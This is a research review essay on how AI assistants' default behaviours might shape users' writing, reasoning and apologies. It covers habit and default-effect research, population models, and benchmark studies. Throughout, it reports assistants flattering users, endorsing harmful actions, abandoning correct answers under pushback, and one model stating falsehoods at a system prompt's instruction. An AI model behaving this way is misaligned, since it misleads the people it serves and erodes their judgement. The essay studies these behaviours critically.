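# How the default behaviour of AI assistants changes the habits of their users

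## What a default is and how it could form a habit

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Its default behaviour is what it does unless the user asks for something else. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether people who encounter the same defaults day after day start to write, reason and treat one another differently, and whether any difference lasts after they close the app.

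Suppose someone loses their temper with a colleague, Sam, in a meeting. That evening they ask an assistant to help with an apology email, and add that it should say they are sorry if Sam took offence. The assistant first says that anyone would have been frustrated. It then writes a complete four-paragraph email with a subject line, which includes the sentence they asked for and is ready to send.

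The user asked for very little of this. The assistant has heard only one side of the quarrel, yet it treats the user's frustration as justified. Agreement or praise beyond what the case deserves is flattery, which the research literature calls sycophancy. The reply is also verbose, with four paragraphs where two sentences might do. "Sorry if Sam took offence" is a weak apology because it leaves open whether the user did anything wrong, and a friend reading the draft might have pointed that out. The assistant included the phrase without objection, which is deference. It could have helped by asking what the user regrets or by commenting on a draft. Instead it wrote the whole email, so a user who sends it unchanged has outsourced the apology.

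The example is invented, and only tests can show how often real assistants behave this way. The four behaviours count as defaults because a few more words in the request, such as "two sentences" or "ask me what happened first", could have changed any of them.

### Defaults, habits, norms and skills

A default is part of how the assistant behaves, such as the four-paragraph length. A habit is something a person does with little thought because they have done it often in the same situation, such as opening the assistant whenever an awkward message is due, before working out what they want to say. A norm is a group's shared expectation about how people behave or ought to behave. If Sam's office came to expect four polished paragraphs after every quarrel, so that two honest lines looked curt, the norm there would have changed, even for staff who had never used an assistant.

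*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a learned behaviour, based on relevant knowledge, that a person uses to accomplish a task effectively. The paper's examples are arithmetic and flying an aeroplane. Writing an apology that the other person accepts would be another. The paper distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, which people draw on to learn and use any skill.

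Habits, skills and norms can change separately. A good writer may get into the habit of having an assistant write every email and still keep the skill for a long time. A norm can shift around people who have changed nothing themselves. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical family in which one member grows more certain about politics through talking to a chatbot, and the whole household comes to accept lower standards of checking. The example illustrates a proposed research framework and is not a finding.

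"Default" also covers a product's settings, including which model answers. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that from 9 October 2026 Google limited free Gemini accounts to one model, Flash-Lite, and withdrew Flash and Pro. Users can try to override a default in the model's conduct, such as agreeing with them, by asking it to behave differently. But a free user who wants Pro back has to pay, so this setting is closer to a rule than a default. When a company swaps the model, the tone and length of answers and the model's readiness to object may change for every free user at once, without any action on their part. Because free and paid users can get different models, research on a paid model may not describe what free users experience.

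### How repetition could train a user

Companies train AI models partly towards answers that people rate highly, which helps to explain why the defaults are agreeable. Users are trained too, in the older sense of learning through repetition and reward. *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) describes a habit as a learned association between a context and a response, which forms as people repeat what has brought a reward. Each repetition strengthens the association a little, until the context alone brings the response to mind and the person acts without making a decision.

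In the case of the email, the cue is an awkward message the user has to write. The response is to open the assistant and give one's own account of events. The reward is reassurance and a finished text within seconds. The user can form this habit without intending to. According to Wood and Rünger, people typically form these associations as a side effect of pursuing another goal, such as making coffee or, here, getting the apology over with.

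Much of daily life is habitual. In a study that asked participants to record once an hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling, about 43% of actions were things they did almost every day, usually in the same context. Skilled work also involves habit. *Habit Formation to Enhance Implementation of Evidence-based Practice* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 1,975 healthcare professionals, in which habit and everyday clinical behaviour had a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

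Habits can lead people to act against their preferences. Wood and Rünger describe an experiment in which researchers gave stale popcorn to filmgoers in a cinema. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more of it than those with a weak habit, even when they disliked it. Habits also narrow the search for alternatives. People who habitually cycled or drove looked up less information and considered fewer options when choosing how to make a journey. By analogy, a user who habitually accepts the assistant's first draft might stop thinking of other ways to use the assistant.

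In the other half of the popcorn experiment, people with the same strong cinema habit watched music videos in a campus meeting room, and they ate little of the stale popcorn. Their habit did not carry over to the new setting. If habits formed with an assistant work the same way, people may not take much of what they pick up in the chat window into other settings. Someone who accepts flattery from a program, for example, may be no quicker to expect it from colleagues.

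Habits also take time to form. *Exploratory study of the impact of perceived reward on habit formation* cites a study in which habits for healthy eating, drinking and exercise took from 18 to 254 days to level off. An hour-long experiment can therefore record the response and the reward, but it can hardly show a habit forming.

### Cognitive offloading

Skills can also fade because a person stops practising them, which does not require a habit to carry over from one setting to another. This can happen through cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert define in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Calculators, satellite navigation and the internet are familiar technological cases, and Cash and colleagues note that people have long worried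 that such aids cause mental decline. They reason that people need practice both to acquire a skill and to keep it, so a tool that does the work also removes the practice.

Older tools mostly took over one part of the work. Someone with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, and someone with a search engine still has to open the pages, compare them and put together an answer. An assistant can supply the comparison, the conclusion and the reasons for it at once. Risko told TIME (2026), "It's starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours." In the apology to Sam, those things are who was at fault, how much to concede and what tone to take, and the assistant's reply offers an answer to all of them before the user has thought about them.

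Unlike a calculator, which gives both parties to a dispute the same total, an assistant can give an answer that depends on whose account it is given. If it has only Sam's account of the meeting, it might reassure Sam just as warmly. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues similarly contrast chatbots with earlier information technologies, which mainly retrieved, filtered and ranked material. Chatbots hold long private conversations, tailor their answers to the user and tend to agree. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues fear this will lead to "drift", a gradual and often unnoticed shift in what a person believes or does.

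How much practice a person loses depends on how much of the task they hand over. Cash and colleagues give the example of a student with a maths problem, who can have the AI submit the answer, read through its solution afterwards, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. They expect these options to affect the student's thinking differently. A student who types in the problem and nothing else gets whichever kind of help the assistant gives by default.

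Offloading is not harmful in itself, and some writers think the alarm is overdone. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers' theory of the "extended mind", which holds that a person's mind includes the tools they think with as well as the brain. People counted with notches in bone long before they had spreadsheets, and delegation has mostly served them well. Cash and colleagues are also fairly optimistic about basic abilities, because training on mental tasks tends to improve performance on those tasks and little else, which suggests that general capacities are hard to change in either direction. They are not certain, since schooling does seem to change such abilities modestly, and nobody yet knows what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, would do.

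The worry therefore applies only to particular skills that a person still needs to use without help. Long division may not be one of them, but apologising probably is, because the user will sooner or later meet Sam in person.

### From one user to a population

The subject has drawn attention beyond individual cases, such as one person's weaker apologies, because so many people use so few assistants. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which seems to cover all the company's products. Rijo reports that in October Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. He also cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts Americans sent to seven leading assistants in June 2026, and Gemini 30%, though Comscore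 did not disclose the size of its panels.

The two user totals shouldn't be added together, because one is weekly, the other is monthly, and many people use both assistants. They also don't measure how often people return, which is what matters for habit. Someone who opens Gemini once a month counts the same as someone who opens it every hour, and Alphabet's results contained no figure for daily use. The totals do show that many people are exposed to these assistants. Five claims have to hold for that exposure to change the habits of a population.

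1. Users keep the default. They seldom ask for a shorter reply, for criticism, or for a hint in place of an answer.
2. The default changes what they do. With a different default they would have sent another email, or felt less sure that Sam was to blame.
3. The change carries over to times when they are not using the assistant.
4. The change runs the same way in many people. If flattery makes some users more stubborn and puts others on their guard, the average may barely move.
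5. The sum is large enough to matter, next to everything else that affects how people write, think and behave.

Even good evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Many people could keep a default that makes no difference to them, and a default could have a strong effect during use that disappears afterwards. Effects could carry over in at least two ways. A habit could spread to new settings, or a skill could weaken from lack of practice, and the popcorn experiment gives more reason to doubt the first than the second. Some changes in a population do not require carry-over. If enough people send emails that an assistant wrote, the average email will change even if their own way of writing does not. The fifth claim also involves a value judgement, since "enough to matter" depends on what people gain in exchange and on how small shifts add up across a population.

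In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets which version of a tool, so the groups should be alike on average in every other respect. Researchers can then attribute a later difference to the tool if it is larger than chance would likely produce. Cash and colleagues describe one such experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students practised new mathematics with an AI that would solve the problems for them, with an AI tutor that held back the answers, or with no AI. Everyone then took a test without help. Students who had used the answer-giving AI did worse than those who had practised without AI, while the tutored students did no worse. This is strong evidence that the answer-giving AI caused the lower scores, and that its effect carried over to work done without it. But the researchers decided who got which tool, so the experiment can't show which one students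 would choose or keep using on their own.

A before-and-after comparison follows the same people or institutions across a change. Budzyń and colleagues, also discussed by Cash and colleagues, compared how often endoscopists found adenomas (growths in the bowel that can become cancerous) before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool with how often they found them afterwards in examinations without the tool. The detection rate fell. Such comparisons can cover months of real work, which few experiments do. But anything else that changed in the same months, such as the mix of patients or the workload, can be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

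*Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a survey by Michael Gerlich, which found that frequent users of AI tools scored markedly lower on critical thinking. The tools may have weakened their thinking, people who dislike hard thinking may use the tools more often, or age and education may influence both. Dolan reports that the pattern was stronger among younger users, and that better-educated users tended to keep their analytical skills. A survey that measures people only once cannot separate these explanations. It is far better suited to the first claim in the chain, about how many people leave the defaults alone, so long as researchers do not rely too heavily on the reasons users give for doing so. Wood and Rünger found that people who often do something tend to infer that they meant to do it.

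## Theory: how small effects on individuals add up across a population

### Why people keep defaults

Behavioural economists were studying defaults, mostly on forms, long before ChatGPT existed. In countries where people are registered as organ donors unless they tick a box to refuse, well over 90% stay registered, while far fewer sign up in countries where they have to tick a box to agree.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons of this sort, covering 73,675 people. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how far individuals typically are from the average, and expressing effects in SDs lets researchers compare studies that measured different things. In yes-or-no choices, the default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

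The paper discusses three explanations. Switching takes effort, people read the default as a recommendation, and they treat the preselected option as something they already have, so any alternative feels partly like a loss. All three could apply to the apology to Sam. Asking for another version takes effort, the four paragraphs look like what a competent apology should be, and once they are on the screen, cutting one feels like throwing something away.

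Coders rated how strongly each study drew on each explanation. Defaults worked better when they resembled a recommendation or the status quo, but effort made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the experiments made switching hard, as real policies sometimes do. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

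The results also varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found the expected effect, ten found no clear effect and two found that the default backfired. One reason may be how long people took to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that a default had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. People often turn to an assistant to save time, which should favour its defaults. But Jachimowicz and colleagues stopped collecting studies in 2017, so the 27 points reflect forms and tick boxes rather than AI assistants. A form shows the alternative beside the default, but an assistant's reply doesn't show the two-sentence email the user could have had.

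### A shared pull makes people more alike

Suppose that people do keep the default, and that it affects how they write. Let x be the length of the emails a person would write alone, and d the length the assistant prefers. If the assistant pulls everyone a fraction w of the way towards its own length, the new length is

(1 − w)x + wd.

Suppose emails average 80 words with an SD of 30, the assistant's default is 140 words, and w is 0.1, so each person's emails move a tenth of the way to the default. Someone who would have written 50 words now writes 59, and someone who would have written 110 writes 113. The average rises from 80 to 86. The gap between these two people shrinks from 60 words to 54. Every other gap also shrinks by a tenth, so the SD falls by 10%, to 27. The variance, which is the square of the SD, falls by 19%.

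If a random half of the population uses the assistant, the SD falls by only a little over 4%, to about 28.7. Non-users still vary as much as before, and the two groups now differ slightly, with users averaging 86 words and non-users 80.

How the SD changes over time depends on whether the pull changes people's own habits or only the emails they write with the assistant. If it changes only the emails, the SD stays at 27 while people use the assistant and returns to 30 if they stop. If their habits change too, each pull starts where the last one ended, and after seven rounds the SD has more than halved.

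The fraction w can differ between users. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents a model in which users choose it. Each user wants a particular result, the assistant starts from the average taste, and explaining what one wants takes effort. People with common tastes explain nothing and accept the default. People with less common tastes explain some of what they want and get a blend of their own taste and the default. The most unusual people do the work themselves. Moderately unusual users end up with the results furthest from their own taste, because for them the default is just good enough to keep.

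When everyone in this model uses the assistant, their results vary less than their tastes do, and the more effort it takes to explain what they want, the less the results vary. Moving the default slightly away from the centre of users' tastes also shifts the average result. It barely changes average satisfaction, because the default moves closer to almost as many users' tastes as it moves away from, so a company that tracked only satisfaction could easily miss the shift. The model assumes that users know exactly what they want and can predict what the assistant will do. Users who haven't yet decided what they want might accept the default more readily than the model predicts.

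### Flattery pushes people further along their own way

Flattery has no single target. It pushes each user further in the direction they were already leaning. If the population average is m, a person at x moves to

m + (1 + k)(x − m).

For example, support for a new tax might average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If k is 0.1, each person moves 10% further from the average, so a supporter at 70 moves to 72 and an opponent at 30 moves to 28. The average stays at 50, but the standard deviation rises by 10%, to 22, and the variance rises by 21%.

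Shared text should therefore make users more alike, while flattery should entrench the views they already hold. The same assistant could make people's emails more similar and their politics more divided. If one effect narrowed the spread of a trait by 10% and the other widened it by 10%, they would almost cancel (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99), and a study that measured only the spread would find almost no change. Flattery can also shift the average view. It pushes people in opposite directions on the tax, but after a quarrel it pushes nearly everyone towards believing they were not to blame.

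*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how an assistant could make users more confident without bringing them any closer to the truth. It could do this without crude praise, by choosing what to tell them according to what they already suspect.

The prediction that AI assistants entrench their users' leanings failed a large test. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to discuss it with an AI or not. The AI flattered them by offering 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet compared with no chat, the chat narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 SD. Of 249 researchers asked to forecast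 the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. An AI instructed to flatter more also narrowed the gap, but by less.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it and use the information that remains. In terms of the two formulas, the conversation pulled everyone towards what the facts supported more strongly than it pushed them outwards. On this account, flattery does harm when there is more of it than users are used to, or when they don't know to expect it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits this explanation, though frequent users may differ in other ways too.

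That is good evidence that people adapt, but flattery could persist even after they do. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents an economic model in which users know the company's policy and the company gains nothing from agreement itself. Flattery still arises in the model because users check an answer less carefully when it confirms what they already thought.

### Small shifts and the extremes

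A change of 0.1 SD, or three words in the email example, is hard to notice in any one person. But if a trait follows a bell curve, a small change in the average or the spread can make a large proportional difference to the number of people far from the middle. The table shows the share of people more than 2 SD above the original average.

| What changes | Share above the line |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28% |
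| Everyone moves up by 0.1 SD | 2.87% |
| One person in ten moves up by 1 SD | 3.63% |
| The spread grows by 10% | 3.45% |
| The spread shrinks by 10% | 1.31% |

If people's confidence that they are right is normally distributed and everyone's rises by 0.1 standard deviations (SD), the group above a line set 2 SD above the original average grows by about a quarter. In a population of 100 million, that is roughly 600,000 more people. The increase matters only if something changes at that line, for example if people above it are too sure of being right to apologise at all.

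The second and third changes in the table have the same average effect, 0.1 SD, but the shift confined to one person in ten moves far more people past the threshold. If an experiment reports only the average effect, readers can't tell which of the two changes occurred.

A shared pull can also make one extreme rarer without changing how common the other is. In the email example, the share of emails under 20 words falls from 2.28% to 0.73%, while the share over 140 words stays the same, because 140 words is the length of the assistant's own emails.

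### From style to thought

Email length is a trivial trait, but Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, could narrow how people write, what views they take and how they reason. Their paper, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

The argument starts with training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word from huge collections of text. English-speaking and well-off populations are overrepresented in that text, and the model is more likely to reproduce its most common patterns. Preference training, which steers the model towards answers that people rate highly, reduces the variety further. Users then accept suggestions that seem good enough and pick up some of the wording and framing. Their texts go into the training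 data for the next models, and the cycle repeats.

Sourati and colleagues illustrate variety in reasoning with the way children sort animals. Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by how they live together, such as by shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Both methods are useful, and a group that has both can notice more. Variety in language carries information too. Repetition and missing small words can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and an assistant that polishes a patient's writing could remove them.

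Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which language models made writing styles more similar. There is much less evidence for the step in this chain from similar texts to similar minds. Sourati and colleagues themselves list the long-term effects on thinking as an open question because studies that follow people over time are lacking. They also grant that variety has drawbacks, since a standard language makes coordination easier and can protect dialect speakers from prejudice.

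Schools and television standardised people too. Sourati and colleagues argue that assistants differ because they can provide the finished argument, whereas people still have to absorb and apply what schools and books teach them, which each person does a little differently. Similarly, television sent the same words to millions of homes, but viewers still wrote their own letters. This argument is convincing for work that people hand over to an assistant, but less so for a student who reads an assistant's explanation, which is a lot like reading a textbook. And if schools did make whole countries write and reason more alike, that is a reason to think assistants could as well.

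Computer scientists have an older version of this worry, which they call algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. An earlier version of the article, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), cites Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) for the claim that decisions can get worse overall when everyone uses the same algorithm, even if it is the best one. Suppose someone asks three friends whether an apology is good enough, and each friend is wrong 10% of the time. If they judge independently, all three are wrong together once in a thousand cases. If all three paste the draft into the same assistant, which is also wrong 10% of the time, they are all wrong together once in ten. Each friend is as accurate as before, but the second and third opinions now add nothing. In practice the difference is smaller, since friends tend to share blind spots anyway.

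### When users and assistants change each other

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a community could lose knowledge while each member makes better decisions. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as when they will need the money. People who study the subject learn both at once. Some of the general knowledge reaches others, for example when a programmer fixes a rare fault and posts the solution online, but the person who did the studying gets little reward for helping them.

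An AI that gives good personal recommendations takes away much of the reason to study. Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge, e the effort each person puts into learning, and I the number of people who pool what they learn. From one period to the next,

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²,

where λ is how much a unit of effort teaches the community and Σ² is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. More accurate AI lowers e, so less new knowledge comes in. Lower X also makes a person's own study less useful, which lowers e again. If people readily cut their effort when the reward falls, and the AI is accurate enough, X declines to zero from any starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. In their model people can be better off with a less accurate AI, while better ways of pooling human knowledge always help.

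The result depends on the strong assumptions that knowledge of one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge, that everyone is alike and lives for one period, and that the AI adds nothing to general knowledge. The last assumption is clearly too strict, since the paper's introduction describes AI helping scientists design new proteins. In an extension where the AI generates some knowledge itself, X still falls but stops above zero.

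Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the paper's model treats people as identical and leaves out overlapping generations. Robbins argues that including differences between people and overlapping generations would change the paper's main results about stability. The equation partly supports this. If a few enthusiasts, or grandmothers, keep learning and teaching whatever the AI can do, e never reaches zero and neither does X. The objection doesn't rule out a decline short of collapse, but the paper doesn't estimate how large that decline would be in any real field.

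Castro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about style. In their simulations, everyone uses an AI assistant, and each new assistant learns from the output of the last. Variety can rise temporarily after the first round, but it falls over the long run. If nobody's tastes are more than a certain distance from the average, all output eventually becomes identical. If people can opt out of using the assistant, those with the most unusual tastes do, and their work keeps some variety in the training data.

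An AI's bias can also build up through conversation, because people pass on opinions that the AI has already shifted. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a network of people who influence one another while an AI shapes some of what passes between them. The average opinion moves in the direction of the AI's bias, and moves further when people are less stubborn. As a simplified calculation, suppose each person gives weight s to their original view and 1 − s to what they hear, and the AI adds a bias b to everything they hear. The average eventually moves by b(1 − s)/s. If b is 0.05 SD, the average moves by 0.05 SD when s is 0.5, and by 0.2 SD, four times the bias, when s is 0.2.

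### Rival and personalised assistants

The email example has so far assumed that everyone uses an assistant with the same default. Competition between assistants does little to prevent the loss of variety if people choose one at random. If one assistant defaults to 50 words and another to 110, and each moves its users a tenth of the way towards its default, the SD falls to 27.2 words, compared with 27 for a single assistant. If people who write short emails choose the 50-word assistant and people who write long ones choose the other, the SD falls only to about 29.4, although people within each group still become more alike.

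Specialisation among AI systems may matter more than the number of brands. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. In the model, replacing several systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, with one global system makes people's learning worse on at least one subject.

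A personalised assistant has a different target for each user. Suppose it aims at m + p(x − m), where p is how far it adapts to the user. This multiplies the SD by 1 − w(1 − p). With w at 0.1, an assistant that ignores the user (p = 0) cuts the SD by 10%, one that goes halfway (p = 0.5) cuts it by 5%, and one that matches the user exactly (p = 1) leaves it unchanged. At p = 2 the assistant overshoots, pushing users further in the direction they already lean, and the SD grows by 10%, as in the flattery model.

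Customising an assistant may also fail to make its output fit the user. Sourati and colleagues describe studies in which models instructed to write as a member of a particular group produced stereotypes of that group. In Castro and colleagues' model, custom instructions help because users can explain what they want with less effort, so people who never write any don't benefit.

Even accurate personalisation can harm users over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a population in which everyone has an assistant that keeps a running record of its user's values and pulls the user towards them. Because the record lags behind, the assistant pulls users towards values they held in the past. When circumstances change, people with strongly aligned assistants adapt late, and they go on trusting the assistant because it still agrees with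 them. The simulation assumes that some set of values suits the times best, which is debatable for politics or religion but easier to accept for office manners. For example, someone who has decided to start apologising properly would still get drafts in their old style, without proper apologies.

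## Tests of the assistants: what they do when nobody adjusts them

Researchers test an assistant's default behaviour by sending it a fixed set of requests that don't specify a tone or length, then scoring the replies. Most studies collect thousands of replies, so another language model usually scores them, and careful researchers check a sample of its scores against human judgement.

These tests show what users are exposed to, but they can't show that anyone's habits have changed, because no users take part. They also simplify what users encounter, since researchers usually access the models through a programming interface, without the memory of earlier chats that an app such as ChatGPT may use.

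### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers. One set of requests contained 3,027 open questions about personal matters, each paired with a human answer from an advice columnist or a popular Reddit comment. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified whether each reply endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do. Of the human answers that took a clear position, 39% endorsed the asker's actions or plans. The models' average rate was 48% higher, according to the paper.

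That figure is a difference in percentage points. A preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists the rate at which each model endorsed the asker. The rates run from 77% to 94% and average 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher than the rate for people and more than twice as high. If the figure were a ratio, the models' average would be about 58%. The "49% more often" in the paper's summary also means percentage points.

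Both rates leave out most of the replies. Cheng and colleagues counted only open endorsement and open disapproval, because human annotators often disagreed about whether a reply endorsed the asker indirectly or was neutral. This excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and about two-thirds of the human ones. According to the preprint's counts, when those replies are included, the models openly endorsed the asker in about 25% of replies, against 12% for people, and openly disapproved in about 3%, against 19%. The models therefore differ from people largely in how rarely they object. The human answers may also be harsher than a friend's would be, because strangers on Reddit lose nothing by being blunt.

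The study's second source was r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Of the three sources, it is the closest to the apology to Sam. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the rate at which humans cleared the writer is 0% by design. The models cleared the writer in 51% of the posts. They had to choose between two labels, and random choice would have cleared about 50%, so the 51% alone is weak evidence of flattery. When the models could answer freely, the rate was 56%.

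*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark (standard test) from the same research group, addresses this problem by presenting each quarrel twice, once from each side. The models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases, compared with about 25% for random answers. Some of this may be general leniency, but that makes little difference to the people asking. If Sam and the user each described the meeting to an assistant, both could easily end up feeling blameless.

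The remaining 6,560 requests were sentences in which people described potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these actions, again counting only replies with a clear position, with a range from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. Open endorsements made up about 10% of all replies. There was no human comparison.

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models. The broadest test of newer ones comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who sent opening messages about the 30 decisions in their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model received every decision twice, from users leaning in opposite directions. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against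 it, whereas an even-handed adviser would give both users much the same arguments. The earliest models favoured the user's side slightly less than later ones did, and there has been no significant trend since 2024.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, reports that flattery has fallen in its own models. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier found flattery in 9% of these (Anthropic, quoted in Willison 2026), including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on artificial conversations about relationships. This model flattered users half as often on that topic as the previous version, Opus 4.6, and less often in other areas too.

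The 9% doesn't contradict the 79% that Cheng and colleagues found for an older Claude model. Anthropic used a classifier to detect undeserved praise and a failure to push back, and counted these as a share of all guidance conversations. Cheng and colleagues counted every open endorsement, deserved or not, as a share of the replies that took a clear position.

The improvement disappears on a broader test, Anthropic's model-auditing tool *Petri 2.0*, which scores both how often a fault occurs and how serious it is. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 scored about the same on flattery as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. Flattery has therefore fallen in one company's model, on a topic the company targeted and by the company's own measure, but there is no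 sign yet of a fall across the market.

### Deference

A simple test of deference is to ask an assistant a question, then ask "are you sure?" In an experiment by Laban and colleagues, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models changed their answers after this question 46% of the time, averaged over seven tasks. Some of the changes corrected mistakes, but overall the models became less accurate.

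SycEval, a benchmark from 2025, asks a model questions with known answers and then has a simulated user object, so that researchers can count how often the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one. The objections come in four strengths, from a simple contradiction to one with a citation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran a version with 1,000 mathematical and medical questions on three small open models. SmolLM3 dropped correct answers at a rate of 43%, Tülu 3 at 46% and OLMo 3 at 68%. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are far larger, so these rates may not apply to them.

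An assistant should reconsider when a user offers a new argument with a source, but the models often ended up with the wrong answer. How often this happens also depends on how the user objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that SycEval varies the timing and the strength of an objection together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed the model's answer. It also cites research in which phrasing the user's message as a question instead of a statement substantially changed the amount of flattery. Someone who asks whether "sorry if Sam took offence" is a good apology may therefore get a different reply from someone who insists that it is.

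Real conversations show a similar pattern. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that in Anthropic's study, Claude flattered users in 18% of the conversations where they pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. The pushback may have caused the difference, but people may also push back more on subjects such as relationships, where flattery is already common.

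Newer models aren't reliably firmer under pressure. Anthropic's expert testers found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", despite its good overall score. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to state something false when the falsehood seemed to do little harm. Those instructions came in the system prompt, which the business offering an assistant usually writes and the user usually doesn't see. Such deference to a business may affect what users are told even when they haven't pushed back.

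### Length and finished work

Verbosity is harder to score than a wrong answer because people disagree about how long a reply should be, but companies sometimes publish average lengths. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which documents the models that ChatGPT adopted in August, gives them for HealthBench, a test made up of conversations about health. The two new models, Sol and Luna, averaged 1,514 and 1,567 characters, or roughly 250 words. That is about a fifth shorter than the 1,922 characters of their predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, and the new models scored higher. On a version of the test for clinicians, replies grew slightly, from 2,775 characters to just over 2,890 for Sol.

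Tests can reward verbosity. OpenAI explains that longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria on a marking scheme, whether or not the extra text is useful. It therefore deducts about three points out of 100 from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter replies.

The length of an answer can have a large effect on how it is rated. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) used a language model in place of human raters to choose between pairs of answers. The same GPT-4 model won 23% of its comparisons when told to be concise and 64% when told to be verbose. Human raters also tend to favour longer answers, though a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more.

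*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support the user's agency, or ability to make choices and act on them. It covers six behaviours. Three are directly relevant to whether assistants do the user's work for them: asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user, and encouraging learning. The others are correcting misinformation, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, and keeping social boundaries. Language models wrote the test requests and scored the replies.

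Sturgeon and colleagues found that AI assistants gave low to moderate support for users' agency overall, with large differences between companies and between behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so the total score alone may not be enough for a user who cares about a particular behaviour. More capable models did not consistently give more support. The right kind of help also depends on the situation. A student may need a hint, while someone with a train to catch may be right to want the finished email.

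In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students through problems with questions and hints. Users have to turn it on, which suggests that ChatGPT did not reliably offer that kind of help by default.

An assistant can flatter users through the text it writes for them. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes that if a man wants a video call with them, he has to start it, and that they might then make him wait without saying why. Google's Gemini warned that this was likely to damage the relationship. OpenAI's GPT-5 replied that it was fine to set that boundary and offered several ways to word it. GPT-5's reply gives the user both approval and a message to send, and less reason to think about how the man will take it.

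### What changes when a user switches assistant

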